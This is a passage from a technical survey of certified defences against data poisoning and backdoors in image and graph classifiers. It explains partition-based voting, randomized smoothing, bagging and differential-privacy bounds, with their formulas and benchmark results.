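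SS-DPA sorts the images and assigns them to the parts in turn, which is safe because label flips cannot change the order. This makes the parts equal in size, whereas hashing makes some larger than others. Equal parts are better on average because a model usually loses more accuracy from having a few fewer examples than it gains from having a few more. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, replacing hashing with this method raised the median certified robustness from 606 to 645 label flips. The difference was much smaller on the other datasets.

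Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case on the digits 1 and 7, giving each of the 13,007 training labels its own part. A clustering algorithm had sorted the images into two groups without using the labels, so each label was a vote on which group was which digit. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total. No majority vote could do much better, because an attacker who controls half the votes can always force a tie. But the method works this well only because the two digits almost separate without labels.

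### Digits, objects and traffic signs

The main experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign). The last column of the table below gives the median certified robustness, counted in insertions and deletions for DPA and in label flips for SS-DPA.

| Dataset and training size | Method | Base models | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certified robustness |
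|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | DPA | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | DPA | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| | SS-DPA | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| | SS-DPA | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | DPA | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | DPA | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| | DPA | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| | SS-DPA | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| | SS-DPA | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
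| | SS-DPA | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | DPA | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| | DPA | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| | SS-DPA | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

When the MNIST training set is split into 3,000 parts, each model trains on about 20 images and is right half the time, but the ensemble is right on 93.4% of the test images. The ensemble is more accurate because the correct votes all go to one digit and the wrong votes are spread over the other nine. At least half of the test images keep their correct label even when an attacker inserts more than 500 images into the training set.

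On CIFAR-10, the same guarantee covers only nine insertions. Adding more models weakened it, because models trained on 200 photographs each learn too little for their votes to produce a clear majority. With 1,000 models, the ensemble misclassified more than half of the test images even without an attack, so it had no median certified robustness.

SS-DPA avoids this problem on CIFAR-10 because its features come from all 50,000 images. With 250 parts, the median certificate was 124 label flips, and no ensemble of that size can certify more than 125. The base models must therefore have been almost unanimous on half of the test images, and the number of votes was limiting the certificate. Raising it to 1,000 increased the median to 392 flips and lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The best earlier certificate for label flips on CIFAR-10 was 175 flips. These certificates do not protect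 against an attacker who can also alter the images.

The weak DPA result on CIFAR-10 may be due more to the task than to voting. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes the lethal dose conjecture, which concerns how much poison any defence can withstand. The conjecture implies that DPA is close to optimal if its base models use the most data-efficient learning algorithm available. If that is correct, a defender would gain more from models that learn well from few examples than from a better way to count votes. The conjecture remains unproven, and researchers have nevertheless improved the vote counting.

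### Overlapping subsets

DPA's guarantee is based on the worst case, in which every poisoned example moves a vote from the leader to the runner-up. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) found a way to show that many poisoned examples must do less damage than this.

Finite Aggregation splits the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ base models. Each part goes to $d$ models, and each model trains on $d$ parts. With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, there are 1,600 parts and 1,600 models, and each model trains on 32 parts, or one fiftieth of the data. Each model in DPA with 50 parts trains on the same amount, so the base models in the two methods should be about equally accurate. When $d = 1$, Finite Aggregation is the same as DPA.

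Overlap helps because the $d$ models that share a part do not always agree. Without that disagreement it would gain nothing, because there are $d$ times as many votes but each poisoned example also reaches $d$ models, so the two effects would cancel.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. Six DPA models classify a photograph of a cat, and three vote for cat, one for dog, one for deer and one for bird. A single poisoned example can turn one of the cat votes into a dog vote, which leaves cat and dog tied at two each. Finite Aggregation with twelve models and $d = 2$ starts with the same proportions, six votes for cat and two for each of the others. Each part feeds two neighbouring models, and in this example no two neighbours both vote for cat. At worst, one poisoned example therefore removes one cat vote and adds two dog votes, so cat still wins by five to four.

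The certificate carries out this count for every part. For a rival class $c'$, define the damage $a_j$ that an attacker could do through part $j$ by adding up the following amounts over the $d$ models that use it:

- 2 for a model that votes for the leader $c$, since the leader could lose that vote and the rival gain it;
- 1 for a model that votes for some third class;
- 0 for a model that already votes for $c'$.

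The prediction is safe against $r$ changes if, for every rival,

$$\text{the sum of the } r \text{ largest } a_j \;\le\; n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c].$$

DPA's formula would subtract the full $2d$ from the leader's margin for every poisoned part. Finite Aggregation subtracts that much only if all $d$ models trained on the part voted for the leader, and few parts meet that condition when the vote is close.

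With $d = 32$, certified accuracy on MNIST rose from 77.1% to 80.2% against 300 changes. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, it rose from 46.4% to 50.3% against 10 changes, and on GTSRB with $k = 100$, it rose from 30.2% to 35.0% against 15. These were the largest gains on each dataset. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same. However, the defender has to train $d$ times as many models, and small values of $d$ bring little benefit. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 250$ and $d = 3$, certified accuracy was slightly lower than DPA's at some budgets.

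The improvement in radius was uneven. On MNIST, 58% of the test images got a larger radius than DPA's formula would have given them with the same models, and the average increase for those images was about 18 changes. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, 38% of the images improved, typically by a single change.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much certified accuracy understates a model's real protection. They calculated that if the attacker had to choose one poisoned example for all the inputs, DPA with 50 parts could guarantee 68.8% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with a certified accuracy of 67.9%. The gap would presumably grow with the number of changes allowed, but the calculation has to cover every combination of parts the attacker might choose, and they reported it only for a single change.

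### A second vote between the top two classes

In the example with 1,000 models, 170 voted for classes that had no chance of winning. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these 170 models to help decide between the two leading classes. A first round of voting finds those two classes, and in a second round every model votes for whichever of them it scores higher. Even a model that prefers a third class can vote in the second round, because a neural network gives every class a score.

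Suppose that all 170 of those votes went to the same third class, and that 110 of the 170 models score the leader above the runner-up. The leader then wins the second round by 730 votes to 270, so the gap grows from 410 votes to 460. If the leader wins ties, the runner-up needs more than 230 changes to win, compared with more than 205 under DPA.

The certificate is harder to calculate, however, because the attacker has more ways to change the result. One is to eliminate the leader in the first round by raising both other classes above it. The leader is 410 votes ahead of one and 450 ahead of the other. Each poisoned example can move one vote from the leader to a rival, which reduces the leader's margin over that rival by two and over the other by one. The two margins total 860 votes and each example removes three, so the attacker needs at least 287 poisoned examples.

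The attacker could also use about 20 changes to help the third class overtake the runner-up and meet the leader in the second round. But suppose 130 of the runner-up's 210 supporters prefer the leader to the third class. The leader would then win that round by 750 to 250, and the attacker would need more than 250 changes to reverse the result. The certified radius is set by whichever of the three attacks needs the fewest changes, so it is 230.

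The second round can also reduce the radius. If 110 of the 170 models had preferred the runner-up, the result would have been 680 to 320 and the radius 180. Rezaei and colleagues also found that accuracy without an attack fell slightly. They attribute this to the scores being less reliable than a model's first choice.

Over plain DPA, the largest gain in certified accuracy was 4.7 percentage points on MNIST, from 32.4% to 37.2% against 500 changes. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the largest gains were 4.2 and 4.0 points. The run-off requires no extra training, since it only counts the votes of the same models differently. It can also be combined with Finite Aggregation:

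| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, $k = 50$ | Base models | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation, $d = 32$ | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.8% | 49.1% | 36.0% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off, $d = 32$ | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |

Finite Aggregation helps more when the attacker can make only a few changes, and the run-off helps more when the attacker can make many. Most of these differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which was only about 0.2 points for DPA over 16 runs.

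Rezaei and colleagues also report improvements of 12 to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, mostly from a stronger version of DPA rather than from the run-off. This version, suggested by an anonymous reviewer, trains several models on each part from different seeds and averages their scores before the vote. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and 32 models per part, it certified 47.0% of the test images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation. Adding the run-off raised this only to 47.6%.

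Even the averaging result is an outlier. With 16 models per part, the same method certified just 26.0%. Doubling the number of models per part changed certified accuracy by less than one percentage point in the other settings where Rezaei and colleagues tried it.

### Parts made of time periods or graph edges

A defender can also divide the data by time instead of by individual image. Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation trains each base model on data from a different period. Its certificate protects against any number of poisoned examples, provided the attack starts late enough or is short enough. That may suit a company that collects data continuously and has a better idea of when an intruder could have gained access than of how many records the intruder changed.

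Graphs are harder because their data points depend on one another. In a citation network, for example, each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. A graph neural network classifies a paper from its own text and the text of the papers linked to it. An attacker could flip the labels of some papers or add false citations.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extended the DPA theorem to data of this kind. They divide the dataset into objects known to be clean and objects that an attacker may have poisoned. The hash function may use all the clean objects and the one that it is assigning, but no other object that might be poisoned. If one poisoned object can affect at most $d_h$ parts, the prediction is safe against $r$ changes as long as

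$$d_h \cdot r \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\bigl(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\bigr)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The right-hand side is DPA's radius. In the example with 1,000 models, a radius of 205 would shrink to 41 if each poisoned object could reach five parts.

Gosch and colleagues avoid this loss in their own certificates, where $d_h = 1$. They assume that the features of each node, such as a paper's text, are clean. A node's features determine which part its label goes to, and the features of the two nodes an edge joins determine which part the edge goes to. Inserting or deleting an edge therefore affects only one part.

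Satisfying the theorem was easier than training useful models. On the citation network Cora-ML, splitting the data into 281 parts would leave each model with about four labels for seven classes. Even with 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy was about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single network trained on all the labels.

Dividing the edges caused a different problem. With more than 50 parts, the nodes in each part had almost no connections left, and the models performed like a simple network that classifies each node from its features alone. Such a network ignores edges, so attacks on them can't affect it, and a certificate against edge poisoning is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than this network's accuracy. Gosch and colleagues report that an earlier partitioning method for graphs (Li et al., 2025) does not meet that standard.

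One solution is to generate more training data separately within each part. To add labels, the method first copies each labelled node's label to its neighbours, then trains a network on the result and uses it to label the nodes with the most confident predictions. To add edges, a network links nodes that it confidently places in the same class. Each part uses only its own share of the suspect data plus the clean data, so one poisoned object still affects only one vote.

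This brought the ensembles' accuracy back to 70–80% in most cases, and their certificates against edge poisoning now exceeded those of the simple network. Gosch and colleagues tested up to 800 parts. The method relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class, as papers that cite each other often do. Adding edges also takes too much computation on large graphs.

The assumption that node features are clean is harder to relax. Every base model trains on all the features, so an attacker who altered the text of one paper could in principle change every vote.

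## The case for adding randomness to the training set

A partitioned ensemble is safe only if most of its models train on clean data. Adding random noise to the training set allows a different proof, which holds even when every model trains on poisoned data. The defender makes many copies of the training set, alters each copy at random, trains a model on each and returns the label the models predict most often. An attacker's changes reach every copy, but the random alterations mask most of their effect.

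Suppose labels are 0 or 1, and the defender makes noisy copies of the training set by flipping each label with probability 0.3. An example with label 1 keeps it in 70% of the copies and has label 0 in the other 30%. If an attacker flips that label before the defender adds noise, these percentages swap. Flipping that one label therefore makes any particular noisy training set at most $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$ times as likely, and the same limit applies to any result of training on it.

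Now suppose that, with clean data, 1% of the models would answer "no" to some input and 99% would answer "yes". One flipped label can raise the share of "no" answers to at most 2.3%, two to 5.4%, three to 12.7% and four to 29.6%, so "yes" still wins. A fifth flip could in principle raise it to 69%, so the proof guarantees the "yes" answer only for up to four flips.

This technique, called randomized smoothing, was first used to defend against altered test inputs by adding noise to the input. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, pointed out that the mathematics holds for any function, including one that takes a whole training set, trains a model and returns the model's prediction on one input.

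### Random label flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues considered an attacker who can flip up to $r$ labels but cannot alter any features. Let $q < 0.5$ be the probability with which the defender flips each label, and let $p < 0.5$ be an upper bound on the chance that noisy training gives the other prediction. The prediction is certified if

$$r \;\le\; \frac{\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\bigl(q/(1-q)\bigr)}.$$

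The proof compares two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The first is between the noisy versions of two label sets that differ in $r$ places. It equals $r(1-2q)\log\bigl((1-q)/q\bigr)$, so every extra flip adds the same amount. The second is the divergence an attacker needs to move an outcome's probability from $p$ to one half, which is at least $-\tfrac12\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)$. The formula is the condition that the first must not exceed the second.

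With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.3$, the numerator is $\log 0.0396 = -3.229$ and the denominator is $0.8 \times \log(0.3/0.7) = -0.678$. This gives $r \le 4.76$, so the formula certifies four flips, the same as the simpler argument above. The formula is not tight. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe an exact but slower calculation that certifies about twice as many flips, though in this example it certifies seven.

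More noise makes each of the attacker's flips matter less. With $q = 0.4$ and $p$ still at 0.01, the formula certifies 19 flips. But models trained on noisier labels disagree more, and if $p$ rose to 0.2, the certificate would shrink to two flips. In the experiments on harder datasets, small amounts of noise worked best.

Taken literally, the method requires training a new model for every noisy copy of the labels. A linear model fitted by least squares avoids this. Let $h(x)$ be the list of features that describes an input $x$, let the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the features of the training examples, and let $y$ be their labels. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the model's score for $x$ is

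$$h(x)\,(X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y \;=\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i ,$$

and it predicts 1 when the score is at least one half. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the features and not on the labels. Once the defender has computed them, "retraining" on new labels just means adding up the same coefficients with different values of $y_i$.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then removed the need to sample labels. The noise flips each label independently, so the score is a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality bounds the chance that it lands on the wrong side of one half. The resulting certificate is deterministic, and on most of the datasets computing it took no noticeably longer than an ordinary prediction.

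They tested this on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Against an undefended network, a simple attack changed more than 99% of the test predictions with at most 23 flips each. With $q = 0.0001$, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips. With so little noise, certifying 23 flips requires $p$ to be around $10^{-185}$. The Chernoff bound is essential here because no feasible number of sampled models could show that an outcome is that rare. The CIFAR-10 certificate of 175 flips that SS-DPA overtook also came from this method.

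These results depend on good features that the attacker has not influenced. For Dogfish, the features came from a network trained on a separate set of photographs that excluded dogs and fish. A linear model on raw pixels would have the same guarantee but would probably be too inaccurate for the guarantee to be useful.

### Noise on the images

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses smoothing to defend against backdoors. The attacker plants the backdoor by relabelling $r$ training images and adding a small pattern $\delta$ to each. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of every training image, trains a model, and repeats this with fresh noise.

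Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The certificate holds if

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt r}\,\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the size of the pattern, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 1.16 for one poisoned image and 0.116 for a hundred. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a patch that turns four black pixels white has size 2, so this certificate would not cover it even in a single training image.

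The proof also guarantees only that the triggered test image gets the same label as it would from a model trained on the same images without the pattern. The attacker's false labels remain in both training sets, so the proof does not cover the harm those labels do on their own. Weber and colleagues state that a system protected by RAB can still be vulnerable to label flips.

They trained 1,000 models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Each certificate had a confidence level of 99.9%. To limit computation, they fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, or 60 and 50 images respectively. All patterns had size 0.1.

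Weber and colleagues scored RAB only on triggered test images that had fooled an undefended model. Of these, RAB certified the correct label for 23–24% on MNIST, about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 9–16% on ImageNette. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than four percentage points. When no certificate was required, RAB classified about 40% of the MNIST attack images correctly, while a filter called activation clustering classified 57–64% correctly. On CIFAR-10, RAB did better than all three filters tested. The filters' scores are weak evidence of how they would perform against other attacks, whereas RAB's certified figures hold for any pattern of the same size in the same number of images.

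The models had trained on noisy images and did badly on clean test images, so Weber and colleagues gave each model its own fixed noise to add to every test image. They derived this noise from a hash of the model file, which makes it part of the model and leaves the proof intact. On ImageNette, this adjustment raised certified accuracy for very small patterns from about 20% to about 80%. The mismatch between noisy training images and clean test images may partly explain why an earlier feasibility study, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), found that the approach worked in theory but had limited effectiveness.

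### Random subsamples

Noise on pixels or labels protects only against changes to existing examples. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) describes a defence against an attacker who can modify, delete or insert any $r$ examples. The defence is bagging, an old method that trains each model on a small random sample of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Unlike DPA, bagging allows training itself to be random.

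Most samples contain no poison. Let $n$ be the size of the training set and $k$ the number of examples in each sample, drawn with replacement so that an example can appear twice. If the attacker modifies $r$ examples, a sample misses all of them with probability $(1 - r/n)^k$. For MNIST, with $n = 60{,}000$, $k = 100$ and $r = 100$, that is 84.6%. At worst, the attacker controls the remaining 15.4% of the votes and moves all of them from the leader to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the leader is ahead by more than twice that share, or 31 percentage points. In general, ignoring a tiny rounding term, the condition for modified examples is

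$$p_A - p_B \;>\; 2\,\Bigl(1 - \bigl(1 - \tfrac{r}{n}\bigr)^k\Bigr).$$

Jia and colleagues proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the models learn. Smaller samples are less likely to contain poison, but they produce less accurate models. Increasing the number of parts in DPA involves the same trade-off.

With 1,000 models and $k = 100$, bagging certified 91.1% of the MNIST test images against 100 arbitrarily changed examples. The confidence level was again 99.9%, but now applied to all 10,000 certificates together. The base models need to learn well from a few examples, and features from a network pretrained on other photographs greatly improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. As with fine-tuning under AGT, using these features assumes that nobody has poisoned the pretrained network.

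Jia and colleagues compared bagging with earlier noise-based methods on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. Against 50 poisoned images, bagging certified 96.95% of the test set, and the noise-based methods certified nothing. Much of that difference comes from how the methods count changes. Methods that add noise to pixels and labels count each altered value, and replacing one image can alter 784 pixels and a label. Their certificate would have to cover 39,250 altered values to protect against 50 replaced images. Noise would be more useful against an attacker who can alter only a few pixels per image than this comparison suggests.

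### Subsampling and noise together

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combined the two kinds of randomness. It draws a random sample of the training set, then randomly changes some of the features, and where necessary the labels, of each example in it. To defend against backdoors, it also changes features of the test input. The attacker may alter up to $r$ training examples and the test input, with the same limit on how many features can change in each. The guarantee is stronger than RAB's because it compares the poisoned model's answer on the triggered input with the clean model's answer on the clean input.

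Bagging's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls the model trained on any sample that contains poison. BagFlip can still rely on some of these samples, because its added noise partly hides a change to a few pixels. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can alter one pixel in each poisoned training image but cannot alter the test image. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each row and computed the results at a confidence level of 99.9%.

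| Share of training images poisoned | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 94.5% | 66.8% | 0% | 0% |
| BagFlip, each pixel changed with probability 0.1 | 93.6% | 76.0% | 27.7% | 0% |
| BagFlip, each pixel changed with probability 0.2 | 90.7% | 73.9% | 46.2% | 24.2% |

If the attacker can rewrite whole images, the noise mostly weakens the certified defence. With 0.53% of the MNIST training set poisoned in this way, bagging certified 61.5% of the test images, while the two versions of BagFlip certified 56.7% and 39.2%.

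BagFlip's backdoor results were better than RAB's on easy tasks. When the models only had to tell the digit 0 from 1, and the attacker could alter one pixel, BagFlip certified 96.5% of the test images with 1.5% of the training data poisoned, while RAB certified none. BagFlip also produced useful backdoor certificates for all ten MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware detection dataset, its certified radius was almost zero.

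The BagFlip certificate takes more computation than the others. Zhang and colleagues needed 85 hours on one processor core to compute a table of certified radii for every possible vote count. A sound approximation cut this to two hours. Bagging's table took 16 seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the method in the 2020 feasibility study would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory to build a table for all of MNIST.

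### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee for people whose records appear in a dataset. A training algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The algorithm achieves this by adding noise during training. This section's opening example used the same idea, since flipping labels with probability 0.3 limits the effect of one label to a factor of 2.33.

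A limit on what one record can reveal is also a limit on what one poisoned record can do. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on attacks. Let $J(T)$ be the attacker's expected cost when the algorithm trains on $T$, for example how far the model remains from the one the attacker wants. If $T'$ differs from $T$ by at most $r$ changes, and costs cannot be negative, then

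$$J(T') \;\ge\; e^{-r\varepsilon}\,J(T).$$

The factor applies once for each poisoned record, so the protection weakens exponentially as their number grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, one poisoned record can reduce the attacker's cost by at most 26%, but ten can reduce it by up to 95%. The same calculation works for a single prediction. If a privately trained model gives the wrong one of two labels with probability 1%, then 13 poisoned records can raise this to at most 49.4%, and a fourteenth could raise it above 50%. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would certify the prediction against more poisoned records, but it requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

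Private training of neural networks usually gives a weaker form of differential privacy, which adds a small allowance $\delta$ to the probabilities. With this allowance, a finite number of poisoned records might bring the quantity the attacker wants to minimise down to zero. In the comparison on the digits 1 and 7, Jia and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with a nonzero $\delta$, and the certified accuracy against 50 poisoned images was zero. The bound may be pessimistic, though, because the attacks that Ma and colleagues tried did less damage than their theory allowed. It is unclear whether better attacks would close the gap.

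The noise has to enter the training algorithm. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) explains that adding noise only to test inputs does not make training private, and so gives no certificate against poisoning. Zhang and colleagues wrote that differential privacy could not handle backdoors, but later work, including *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), derives backdoor certificates from it.

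### What "with high probability" costs

RAB, bagging and BagFlip give probabilistic certificates because the defender estimates the true vote from a finite number of models. A critic can fairly object that these certificates have some chance of being wrong, so they are not proofs in the sense that a DPA certificate is.

In bagging's MNIST experiment, the probability that at least one of the 10,000 certificates was wrong was at most 0.1%. Most defenders will have much larger doubts about whether they have guessed the attacker's budget correctly. RAB's guarantee is weaker because its 99.9% confidence applies to each prediction separately, so 10,000 certificates could include up to ten false ones on average.

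Keeping the chance of error small weakens the certificates, especially when the vote is close. Jia and colleagues divide a 0.1% chance of error into 100,000 parts to cover 10,000 test images and ten classes, so each estimate has to be very cautious. In their MNIST setting with $k = 100$, if all 1,000 models agree, their formulas certify the prediction against 393 modified examples, compared with 414 if the defender knew that the vote was truly unanimous. If 600 models vote for one digit and 400 for another, the certificate covers only 6 examples, compared with 63 if the defender knew that the split was exactly 60% to 40%. Training 10,000 models and getting the same proportions would raise the 6 to 44.

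The defender also has to fix the division in advance. A defender who has allowed for 10,000 predictions must train new models to certify more. Zhang and colleagues list this as a drawback of their method, since a deterministic ensemble can be reused for any number of predictions. Training 1,000 MNIST networks took them about 16 hours on one graphics processor. That is practical for a research benchmark, but a service that answers millions of queries would have to keep retraining or accept smaller certificates.

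The random draws must also be unpredictable, a requirement DPA does not have. The 99.9% figure holds only if the attacker chose the poison without knowing which examples would go into which sample. An attacker who could predict the draws could concentrate the poison where it would do most damage.

Smoothing does not always require sampling. The Chernoff bound removes the need for it with linear models, and Weber and colleagues found a way to compute the smoothed vote exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples. For bagging with any kind of model, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, replaced the random samples with samples chosen by a hash function. This limits how many models train on any one example, and they report that it makes bagging more robust with almost no downside.

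## Which attacks each certificate covers, including test-time triggers

A certificate against "ten poisoned examples" covers different attacks depending on the method. DPA's certificate covers ten insertions or deletions anywhere in the training set, but only five altered examples. SS-DPA's covers ten false labels but no altered images. Bagging's covers ten examples changed in any way. AGT's covers ten poisoned examples in every batch, which can add up to thousands.

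| | AGT | DPA | SS-DPA | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the budget counts | poisoned examples in each batch | insertions plus deletions in the whole dataset | label flips in the whole dataset | examples changed in any way in the whole dataset |
| Inserted example | covered if training clips gradients | counts as 1 | not covered | counts as 1 |
| Deleted example | covered | counts as 1 | not covered | counts as 1 |
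| Substituted example | covered if training clips gradients | counts as 2 | not covered | counts as 1 |
| Small change to features | covered, even in every example | counts as 2, however small | not covered | counts as 1, however small |
| Label flip | covered | counts as 2 | counts as 1 | counts as 1 |
| Test-time trigger | covered if it belongs to a set fixed in advance | covered only in part | covered only in part | covered only in part |
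| What must stay fixed | initial weights, data order, step size and other settings | hash rule, random seeds, training settings | images and their sorted order, random seeds, training settings | sampling method and training procedure |

A fixed data order matters most when an attacker inserts examples. If training reads a file from top to bottom and the attacker adds one record at the front, the last record of each batch moves into the next, so every batch gains one example and loses one. AGT with clipping covers this if its budget allows one substitution per batch. But if the software shuffles the data with a seeded random generator, one extra record may produce a completely different order, and AGT's assumption fails. DPA avoids this problem with its hash rule and sorting.

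### Poison per batch and poison per dataset

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues point out that AGT's budget $n$ applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. In one of the household power experiments, training took about 200 steps with 10,000 records per batch, and the attacker could alter 100 records in each batch. The resulting bound holds as long as no batch contains more than 100 altered records. It therefore covers any attack that alters 100 records in the whole dataset, and one that alters 20,000 (1% of the data) if they are spread evenly across the batches, but not one that puts 101 altered records in the same batch.

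The wider coverage makes the bounds looser. An attacker limited to 100 poisoned records in total could put them all in the first batch, leaving every later batch clean, but AGT still allows for another 100 at each later step. Comparing AGT's $n$ directly with DPA's radius therefore understates AGT's guarantee whenever training uses more than one batch. However, a defender who only needs protection against 100 poisoned records in total gets the looser bound without benefiting from the wider coverage.

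A per-batch budget fits better when data arrives in a steady stream and an attacker controls a limited share of it. If a company trains on user reports as they arrive and believes that at most 1% of any batch is false, it can set the budget at 1% per batch, however long the attack continues. The false reports would eventually exceed a fixed budget for the whole dataset.

In AGT's MNIST test, every batch contained all 60,000 images, so the budget per batch was also the budget for the dataset. But AGT bounds each step separately, which allows the attacker to flip different labels at each of the three steps. In a real poisoned dataset, the same labels would be false at every step.

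### Altered examples and very small changes

DPA counts an altered example as a deletion followed by an insertion because the alteration can move the example to another part. Suppose there are 1,000 parts and an image's pixel values add up to 5,000. Dividing 5,000 by 1,000 leaves no remainder, so the image belongs to part 0. If the attacker raises one pixel value by 1, the remainder becomes 1 and the image moves to part 1. This changes the training data of two base models, so both of their votes may change.

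The CIFAR-10 certificate of nine insertions or deletions covers only four altered images, because each alteration counts as one deletion and one insertion. Chen and colleagues count the same way in their hash-based version of bagging, where the budget is the number of insertions plus deletions plus twice the number of modifications.

Levine and Feizi also count a label flip as two changes in DPA, but this is stricter than necessary with their pixel-sum rule. The rule doesn't use labels, so a relabelled image stays in its part and affects one vote, as in SS-DPA.

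The voting methods treat a small change to a record the same as a large one. Suppose a faulty sensor may have shifted every reading in a dataset by up to 0.01. Every part may then contain altered data, so every base model's vote may change, and DPA can certify nothing. AGT can use the 0.01 limit in its interval calculation. In one case in the household power experiments, the attacker could make bounded changes to all 10,000 records in each batch, and so to the entire dataset. FullCert also covers this kind of attack.

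With AGT, the size and kind of change can matter more than the number of poisoned examples. On a small two-class problem, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues found that five label flips widened the bounds about as much as small feature changes to 200 examples, because a flip moves a label from 0 to 1 while a feature could move only by $\epsilon$. For models that predict numbers, feature changes widen the bounds more than label changes of the same size, because a feature error enters both the forward and backward passes, while a label error enters only the backward pass.

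### Label-flip tests that trust the images

AGT's MNIST test, like SS-DPA, assumes that the attacker cannot alter the images. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most. An attacker who could alter the images might change those directions, and so change the 32 numbers for every image. AGT's intervals start after this step, so they do not account for that change.

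The assumption may be reasonable for a hospital that produces its own scans and pays an outside firm to label them. It is harder to justify for images and labels collected together from the web.

The assumption also limits what we can conclude from the MNIST comparison between AGT and voting. The AGT paper labels the voting curve as DPA, but the curve comes from a figure in which Levine and Feizi plotted SS-DPA. AGT did not beat voting at any number of flips, but the comparison only covered false labels on trusted images, not attacks that alter or insert images.

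### Whether a vote can stop a backdoor

Researchers disagree about whether partitioning helps against backdoors. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues write that AGT can be used to reason about backdoor attacks and that partitioning approaches cannot. Wang and Feizi write that voting defences protect against backdoors, assuming that the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data.

Let $x$ be a clean input and $x'$ the same input with a trigger. Let $T$ be the clean training set and $T'$ the poisoned one. Full protection means that the attacked model gives the triggered input the label that a clean model gives the clean input, or $L(T')(x') = L(T)(x)$. This follows if two conditions hold:

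$$\text{poisoning condition:}\quad L(T')(x') = L(T)(x')$$

$$\text{trigger condition:}\quad L(T)(x') = L(T)(x)$$

DPA can prove the poisoning condition. Its theorem applies to any input, including a triggered image $x'$. If the votes on $x'$ give a large enough radius, the poison has not changed the answer. The proof holds for triggers of any size or form.

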